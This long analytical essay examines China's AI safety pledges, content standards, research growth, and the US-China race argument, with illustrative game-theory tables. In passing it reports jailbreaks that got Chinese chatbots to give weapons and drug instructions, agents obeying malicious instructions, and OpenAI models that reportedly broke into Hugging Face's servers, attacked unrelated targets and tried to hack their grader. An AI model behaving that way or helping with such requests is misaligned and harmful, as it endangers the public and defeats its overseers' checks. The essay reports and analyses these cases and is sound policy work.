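The missing red lines matter most because a company that promises to test its models, but never says what result would stop a release, can keep its promise and still release any model. Singer suggested that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

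He gave more weight to who backed the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and the alliance behind them had made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary pledge in China may therefore later become the basis for a law. But those earlier rules were largely about controlling content, so the precedent fits Colville's reading at least as well as Singer's.

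### The standard behind the chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration released the standard in March 2025, and it took effect that November. Work on it had begun by February 2024, and Colville argues that the companies therefore knew about it when they signed the December pledge.

According to Colville, the standard tells developers to filter their training data, follow set methods for labelling it, and test the finished model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank must cover every type of content the service generates and every language it supports, and developers must update it at least once a month. The questions test for 31 "main safety and security risks". Foreign developers would recognise some of these, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security.

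A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public artworks as possible forms of extremism. Developers can't ignore such questions because a model must pass the regulator's review before its public launch.

Colville then asked three chatbots (Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1) in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Colville also asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, and it denied that it had happened.

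Colville asked three chatbots one question, and one of them a second, which can show very little. A chatbot may answer differently the next time, and Colville reported no repeated trials and no foreign chatbot for comparison. The answers are enough to confirm that political training exists, which few people doubted, but not to show how thorough it is or whether the same companies also test their models for willingness to help with weapons.

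Colville came closer to that second question later in the year, in another article for the China Media Project. He reported getting DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to produce instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. With Qwen, he used a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years before and that OpenAI had long since blocked. OpenAI closed the project's accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek admitted in its technical papers that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable ones. The company said a separate "risk control system" solved the problem, but Colville had run his tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably switched on.

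This test was also small, but it is much better evidence for his case than the Uyghur question. Chinese regulators had examined these models closely before release, but evidently had not made sure that the models would refuse to help someone grow anthrax.

### Two readings of the same firms

Both readings can be true of one company, because the pledge and the standard cover different things. The pledge is a promise to be open about the limits of a frontier model. The standard involves testing a model with a bank of political questions, on subjects such as Taiwan, which doesn't measure whether the model can help a hacker. A large developer can assign the two jobs to different teams.

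CAICT tests AI models for both unsafe code and sensitive content. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, summarises a report that the think tank published in November 2025. CAICT had tested the safety of code written by 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two models high risk and nine medium. In a test with the company Ant Group, it also found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which the report calls a "new type of content security risk". A foreign safety institute would probably have thought to run only the code test.

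The same mixture appears in the committee that writes China's AI standards. In 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, one vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

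Colville's evidence from the ten companies is weaker than it looks. Firms help to write standards partly to soften rules they will have to obey, so taking part doesn't prove that they share the regulator's idea of safety. Colville also noted that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He took this as a sign that the standard reflects how China understands the pledge, but it could equally mean that China has few AI safety experts and the same ones are asked to work on many different projects.

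His claim about priority is stronger. A chatbot that fails the political questions can't launch, while a company that never tests for loss of control faces no obvious penalty. Singer showed that Chinese companies were willing to make some of the same promises as Western ones, but the text of a pledge doesn't show whether they spend money on the promises that no regulator enforces.

### What three scientists fear

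There is strong evidence that people in China are aware of the risks from AI, though some American officials and analysts have assumed that nobody there discusses them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counters that assumption by reviewing years of speeches and papers by three senior figures.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote, mostly hopefully, about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself and surpass people. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.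 He has also asked for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but his own academy has not produced much safety research.

Zhou Bowen has put more resources behind his words. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should rise together, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. The Shanghai AI Lab has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Logogram is less impressed by the theory. Zhou's roadmap to safe AGI has three layers: approximate alignment, then techniques for intervening in a system, then techniques by which the system reflects on its own values. Some of the entries, such as reliably overseeing a machine smarter than its overseers, are goals nobody has reached. The lab presented its model SafeWork-R1 as safe by design, but trained it much like any other frontier model.

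Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua pioneer who expects AGI to need a body, has worried longest about existing systems. He told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only when machines became as clever as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, a much milder claim than an AI safety researcher would make with the same words. He has also said that machines more intelligent than people would escape human control and that governments should restrict them. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he benefits when people take such warnings seriously.

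Logogram thinks these remarks are very unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, because most were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences and nobody promoted them abroad. It is more plausible that some experts want to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists. That motive best explains interest that is recent and shallow, and is a rather poor explanation for Huang, who was writing about superintelligence in 2015.

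Chinese experts can evidently discuss human extinction from AI more safely than state surveillance. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, and suspended her account after she warned that surveillance and a national online identity system would greatly expand state control. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a large conference in Shanghai in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated", and he remains one of the country's most honoured scientists.

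### A field that grew somewhere else

In 2023 a Chinese user of LessWrong wrote that the forum's readers were fooling themselves about China. Some of them had welcomed a set of Chinese AI guidelines as a hint that Beijing might join a treaty. The user called the guidelines a list of pleasant statements that nobody in China was talking about. Supporters of effective altruism, the charitable movement that funded much early AI safety work, had spent more than five years trying to build an AI safety field in China, but the user could not see one. According to the post, the movement's Chinese forums consisted mostly of expatriates repeating Western ideas in English. The post described Concordia AI (Anyuan in Chinese) as the only significant organisation, and said that only one group did technical alignment work, which its founder paid for.

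One reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence beyond the author's impressions. The post was probably a fair description of that small circle, but its forecast that another five years would change nothing proved wrong within three.

Concordia AI's counts of Chinese papers on frontier safety are the clearest measure of the change. Its database shows a couple of papers a month in 2023. By May 2024, Concordia was finding nearly 15 a month. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about a two-week visit in July 2026, the count had reached 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, when Concordia published its latest annual report.

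These figures are a better measure of research activity than of safety. Concordia counts preprints as well as published papers, and includes work on robustness and jailbreaks alongside work on AI systems that seek power. Research on AI in general also grew quickly in those years, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The podcast's host guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China has caught up if the lower figure is right, but produces perhaps a fifth as many papers if the higher one is.

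Chinese AI safety researchers now study subjects closer to those of Western researchers. Chinese teams have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, whether they deceive people, and whether they behave better when they notice they are being evaluated. In July 2026 Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in Beijing, and speakers at the launch said it was modelled on centres in Berkeley and London.

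The LessWrong author had looked for the field in the wrong place. Much early safety work in the United States came from small non-profits with a rich donor, but China has no such sector, and its safety work developed in universities and state-backed laboratories. The author had warned that effective altruism would put Chinese people off and that the cause would do better without it. The author had also said that colleagues found AI safety interesting and would consider working on it if they were paid well. Both observations fit what happened later. The podcast's host asked one Chinese professor of AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, as some Americans do. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

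### What companies do before a release

Company practice has improved less than research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had published frontier safety frameworks by November of that year, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks, which signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to write, describe the tests a company will run and what it will do as its models become more capable. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that no Chinese signatory had kept its Seoul promises, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

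Elmgren and colleagues also reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had to sign yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round. If so, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its intentions. The disclosures are still self-reported, and the commitments they describe contain no red lines.

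By the summer of 2026 the Chinese frameworks had still not appeared, and only five of ten leading companies were publishing any safety evaluations. The host of The Cognitive Revolution suspects that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own. This is plausible, but the government did not appear to have set red lines either. Ding's newsletter points to an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, explained that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reports to the government. A standards body published guidelines for AI emergencies in late 2025, but they mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

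The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It divides models into green, yellow and red zones, and models in the red zone should not be developed further or released. The lab and Concordia then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, partly with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone. The exercise shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests to an international standard, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

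Concordia also runs a public monitor that scores frontier models for dangerous abilities and for safeguards, and combines the two scores into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk throughout the first year, while the risk index for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose sharply and then fell. The fall suggests that these developers had started to fix some of the problems. But in May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

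The podcast's host argues that OpenAI and Anthropic lift the American average almost by themselves, and that without them most of the difference between the countries would disappear. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which is a reason for caution about his praise of the company. He cites Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who finds Google's and xAI's models easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Chinese ones easier still. This suggests that the difference would shrink without the two companies, but not that most of it would disappear. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

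Chinese developers showed signs of change in autumn 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for hacking. All three steps go beyond the content standard as Colville described it. They came after Chinese models had become good enough at hacking to worry their own developers, and that worry may have done more than the pledge to prompt these steps.

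### A safety institute without staff

China's clearest official response to catastrophic AI risk was a new AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had founded theirs in November 2023, and a group of well-connected Chinese experts soon wanted one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs what happened from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

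Several Chinese speakers endorsed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming that they already were the institute. The government avoided choosing between them. In February 2025, beside the AI summit in Paris, the rivals appeared together as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The leading figures were Yao, Yi Zeng, the government adviser Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. In its Chinese name, the body is a "network" rather than an "association", and "development" comes before "safety".

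The network includes Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories. It also includes an industry ministry research centre that had done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues wonder if the centre's job is to speak for industry. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA doesn't test models. Its main work is to represent China abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, but an official at China's main planning agency has since confirmed that the government supports it.

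CnAISDA has done little since then. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Three months later it still had no staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that it was not meant to change what Chinese companies do. Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, while the people who built it seem sincerely worried about the risks of AI.

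Domestic safety work went to older institutions, so judging the state's priorities by CnAISDA alone would miss most of it. The standards committee got its safety working group, and Concordia AI reports that a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks and AI agents to its benchmark in 2026. Another official body identified 11 threats from AI agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards.

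### How much the state cares

Remler takes the harshest view of Chinese regulation, calling it "an instrument of political control" and saying it is not about safety in the Western sense. He points out that an official 2025 safety framework listed "challenges to existing social order" as a risk, and that developers must register every public AI product with the regulator. Wang agrees that protecting the regime is central to what Beijing means by AI safety, and adds that Chinese experts may advise the government but can't organise pressure on it.

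Both are right about the rules that have force, but Remler's sentence is already too strong as a description of everything the state does. Concordia AI reported that in September 2026 the regulator that polices what chatbots say about politics also warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology. A third version of the framework followed within weeks. Xi had told the World AI Conference in July that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. It would be odd for the state to issue such warnings only to control its citizens.

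It is less clear that safety is a high priority. CAICT's November 2025 report accepted loss of control as a real risk but ranked it medium to low, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that year mentioned AI but created no new duties. When the regulator released its 2025 framework, an official commentary said the framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

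Beijing has put other concerns ahead of growth, contrary to the claim that it would never slow its own companies down. In 2023, Chinese chatbots were delayed by about six months, as Baidu and other companies waited for licences. But officials were worried about what the chatbots might say. No Chinese regulator is known to have held back a model because it could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

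The Chinese state's view of risk differs most from that of AI safety researchers on open weights. Chinese rules apply to services, such as chatbots and apps, not to the underlying models. Officials seem confident that they could remove a dangerous model from Chinese websites and cloud providers, and perhaps find hidden copies by their electricity use. Even if they are right, no other government could do the same, so the release would be permanent outside China.

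### Are catastrophes likelier to start in China?

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers reached a harsher conclusion two years before Remler in *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024). They argued that AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of originating in China because the Party is trying to accelerate AI, has a record of mismanaging crises, and censors information about accidents.

Under *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* on the EA Forum, a reader posted a longer extract that gives the steps of the argument. According to the extract, Chinese funding rewards risky approaches to new technology. The Chinese public was the most optimistic about AI in a 2022 survey, so it was unlikely to demand caution. Earlier campaigns to force an industry forward, from the Great Leap Forward to commercial satellite launches, had ended in disaster. The extract adds that countries that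 think they are slightly behind in a technological race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up.

The point about censorship is the strongest, because containing an accident depends on somebody reporting it quickly, and local officials in China have often had reasons not to. A short list of known Chinese incidents is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. Colville adds a more recent example of a company putting ambition ahead of caution. Hello, a bike-sharing company, moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them on the road by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test vehicles had run over two pedestrians, although China already had safety standards for such cars.

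CNAS's conclusion depends largely on what "originating" means. If the danger is loss of control, it should appear first in the most capable models, which are American. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. If the danger is misuse, weak safeguards on Chinese open-weight models support CNAS's conclusion. But the person misusing one could be in another country, in which case China's record of handling crises would matter much less. CNAS gave no probabilities, and its comparison with other countries rests on analogies with rockets, epidemics and famine.

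The claim about countries that are slightly behind fits China's position well, since its best models trail by months. But it holds only if the people in charge feel they are in a race and would take extra risks to win it. Liang Wenfeng, whose researchers rarely work overtime, doesn't behave that way, and the Chinese leadership has set no deadline for AGI. An American sprint, or new controls that left China further behind, could change both their minds.

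## The argument that the United States must race China

Many people in the American AI industry think the United States has no choice but to sprint, whatever a sprint might provoke in Beijing. Thompson sets out the reasoning he keeps hearing in four steps:

1. America must slow its AI development, or it may build a machine that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
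4. Therefore America can't slow down.

The conclusion follows from the second and third steps alone. The first step makes it alarming, because if all three are true, America must do something it cannot do. Anyone who believes the first step therefore has a strong reason to look for a mistake in the other two.

The word "can't" also expresses a judgement about what is wise. The United States could slow its own companies down, but the argument is that it shouldn't, because falling behind China would be worse than the risk of losing control of AI. Few people know much about both of the dangers being compared.

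### Who can test which step

Whether America must slow down is a question for AI safety researchers, and knowing Chinese politics doesn't help to answer it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why it must. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than those models, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But Epoch AI's JS Denain found the published evidence of self-sustaining acceleration weak that same month.

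Evaluating the claim that America can't slow down unless China does takes expertise in both AI safety and China, and the answer depends on how large a slowdown is proposed. Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of existing safety laws, such as California's SB 53. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a future model. People at AI labs said that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and the next round of rules might add another 1%. Under both sets of rules, a country otherwise able to train a model ten times as big as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as big.

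Amodei is asking for much more than that, since the purpose of pacing is delay. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) considers labs that choose to run their research below full speed, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, while still selling AI services. Parrack thinks the United States can do this and stay ahead of China. Its research lead is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead equal to several years, and it would still have those chips when the slowdown ended.

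*America First* goes further and examines whether the United States could pace its AI development alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, is more cautious. It argues that the US government should make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

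All these estimates depend on how much of China's progress is homegrown, which is partly a question for China specialists. The second step looks false for ordinary safety rules and doubtful for a slowdown of several months. It is most plausible for a halt with no end date.

That leaves the claim that China won't slow down, which is mainly for China specialists to judge. It can mean that China won't go first, that it won't follow if America slows, or that it won't accept the terms America offers. The argument holds only if China would keep racing even if America slowed, but people often support it with evidence about which terms China would accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Someone can agree with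 Salib about the terms and still believe that a deal is possible.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two simple games show the assumptions behind the four steps. In both games, each government chooses whether to pace or race. Each cell lists the payoff to the United States first and the payoff to China second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does.

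| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China paces, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pacing. Promises don't help, because a country that believes the other's promise to pace still does better by racing. The two sides would need a way to detect and punish cheating.

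This table leaves out loss of control. Suppose that a race by either country could end in a catastrophe that hurts both, and that each government counts this risk as a loss of 2. Subtracting 2 from both countries' payoffs in every outcome where either races gives a different game, called a stag hunt.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

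Now pacing is best if the other side paces too (3 against 2), while racing is still best if the other side races (0 against −1). If *p* is the probability that China paces, the United States can expect 3*p* − (1 − *p*) from pacing and 2*p* from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is more than one half. The best choice in a stag hunt therefore depends on how much the United States trusts China to pace, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is best whatever China does.

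The game changes when the feared loss exceeds 1, the amount a country gains in the first table by racing against a rival that paces. The more a government expects to gain from winning alone, the more it must fear losing control before it will prefer mutual restraint.

Avoiding a race requires both governments to have that fear. Suppose Washington counts the loss of 2 but Beijing doesn't. China's payoffs are then those of the first table, so it races whatever the United States does. The United States must choose between 0 and −1, so it races as well. AI safety researchers could therefore convince every official in Washington without preventing a race. Washington also has to know what Beijing fears, and it can't learn that from arguments about machine learning. The *Qiushi* article on threats to human survival and Xi's call for human control are relevant evidence, but neither shows how Chinese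 leaders would weigh the risk against falling behind.

The argument fails in a third case. Suppose the danger from one racer lowers each side's payoff by 2, but the danger from two racers lowers it by 4 because they cut corners to beat each other. If China races, the United States now gets −2 by racing and −1 by pacing, so it should pace whatever China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to think that a race would add danger in this way, by leaving less time for alignment research, drawing money away from it and encouraging secrecy. The paper doesn't show that the extra danger is large enough to make slowing down alone the best choice.

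Real governments don't make a single choice between two options, and companies make most of the decisions. But the tables show that the four-step argument depends on unstated assumptions about fear as well as about Chinese behaviour.

### How big is the prize?

The largest proposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines as enough strategic superiority for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. The argument that AI could provide it begins with recursive self-improvement, which would let even a small lead keep growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless. Finally, the leader would force every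 other AI programme to stop, by threat or attack.

As Amadori and colleagues point out, the argument for racing only works if the leader can control its own AI. People who expect human extinction from superintelligence largely agree with supporters of racing about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they expect its makers to lose control of it. This one technical disagreement can lead the two groups to opposite conclusions about whether to race. Others expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power, in which case winning the race would not bring a decisive advantage.

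As Sheehan summarised it to Thompson, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view is that a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would give a country such a decisive advantage, an idea he says nuclear security specialists find very hard to accept. These two beliefs are compatible because the dilemma in the first table requires only that a country gain something from racing alone, such as a better economy or a stronger military.

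Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The best reply to Sheehan and Fearon is that nuclear specialists know about weapons that people designed. Guessing what a superintelligence could do to a submarine fleet may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them, a comparison that Rendall and colleagues make. But that reply also weakens Bessent's case, because if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence could do, nobody should be confident that its owner would stay in charge of it.

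### Win first, then negotiate

The best-known case for American dominance is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI was improving itself. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and become a formidable competitor, and he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electric power to stay ahead.

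Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let American labs slow down at the most dangerous point and do extra work on alignment. In his account, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. Shortly after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out, but he may simply have invested in what he believed.

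Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and then either accepts America's terms or can be disarmed with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States. They also acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless, which weakens their point about war.

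A more serious problem is that the US government would have to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that had raced for years because every month mattered would also find it hard to give up several months of its lead.

### Slowing down from the front

Amodei also wants to use the time a lead provides to work on safety, but he wants to start now. He moved towards this position gradually. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. A later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came close to the four-step argument. *On The Adolescence of Technology*,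 a reply by a blogger who writes about AI safety, criticises him for ruling out major action on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

His September 2026 essay proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, employee-like access, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would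 confirm that they had.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed further, those projects could pull ahead and would then take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided. If the projects survived those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

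This limit explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with export controls. He thinks even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Yet CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 only about eight months behind, and other estimates of the gap for Chinese models are shorter. The lead is shorter than the time he wants, so the rest has to come from slower Chinese progress, which the controls are supposed to cause, or from an agreement with Beijing.

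In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the last step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins everything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the head of the company now winning the race shouldn't set the pace. That is a good reason to have a government set it, but it doesn't show that the pace Amodei wants is wrong, and Amodei himself asks governments to impose his first step on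 other companies.

Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI, since a country whose models score well on tests may still be unable to build drones. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape its makers' control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. That charge is not entirely fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities.

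The more troubling objection is that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its time to act is running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. And if Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, controls designed to keep it there make the agreement in Amodei's last step harder to reach. Amodei's best defence is that China has little reason to negotiate over something it can get without a deal, so the controls give Washington something to offer. But he would then have to be willing to loosen them, and "holding the line" suggests that he isn't.

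### Who says there is a race?

Some critics reject the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer describes how this happened, drawing on a paper he co-wrote.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned people in US intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, said it would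 let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to justify relaxing copyright rules on training data.

This is strong evidence that companies find the story useful, but weaker evidence that it is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Some of the people in this history were also plainly not motivated by profit. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, Biden's officials became concerned that AGI might arrive suddenly and give whoever built it first a decisive advantage. It links their thinking partly to research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, and discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

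Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also narrower than it sounds. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI may at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent, but he denies that China is now racing for that advantage. The best reply to him is that China's labs have changed since the story of a race took hold. The evidence includes a September 2026 filing on self-training models that Zhipu, not an American lobbyist, wrote for its shareholders in Hong Kong. His claim still holds for the Chinese state, which has no known crash programme, but it no longer describes every Chinese lab well.

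The journalist Garrison Lovely made a more specific attack in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had just recommended in a report a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report, all in the parts that recommended an American race. The report also referred to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and called OpenAI a model. In the same sentence, it defined AGI as at least as good as people and as better than the best of them at everything.

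Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

One reader replied that the mistakes were trivial and that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely cited didn't show what Beijing privately wanted in 2024. Lovely answered that if a commission devoted to China couldn't find evidence of a race, this was evidence against one. But if the commission was as careless as he says, its failure to find evidence means little. His main point doesn't depend on that inference, because anyone proposing a Manhattan Project ought to show that there is a rival to beat. Helberg later became an under secretary of state.

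Even a mistaken belief that the two countries are racing could start a race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Complaints from inside AI safety

Some of the sharpest criticism of talk of a race with China comes from people who share the fear of losing control of AI. Ben Millwood wrote *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* on the EA Forum because he worried that Aschenbrenner had crudely modelled the Chinese Communist Party on the Soviet Union, or even on American expansionism. Millwood's impression was that Beijing cares mainly about its national security, the ethnic Chinese people and Chinese territory. He thought that, beyond places such as Taiwan, it wants only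 as much dominance as it needs to be safe from expansionist powers.

Millwood said he was no expert and hadn't yet read Aschenbrenner's own text on the subject. He asked people who knew more to write something, and thought even summaries at an undergraduate textbook level would help. He also called the Chinese government inhumane, so he was not asking readers to trust it.

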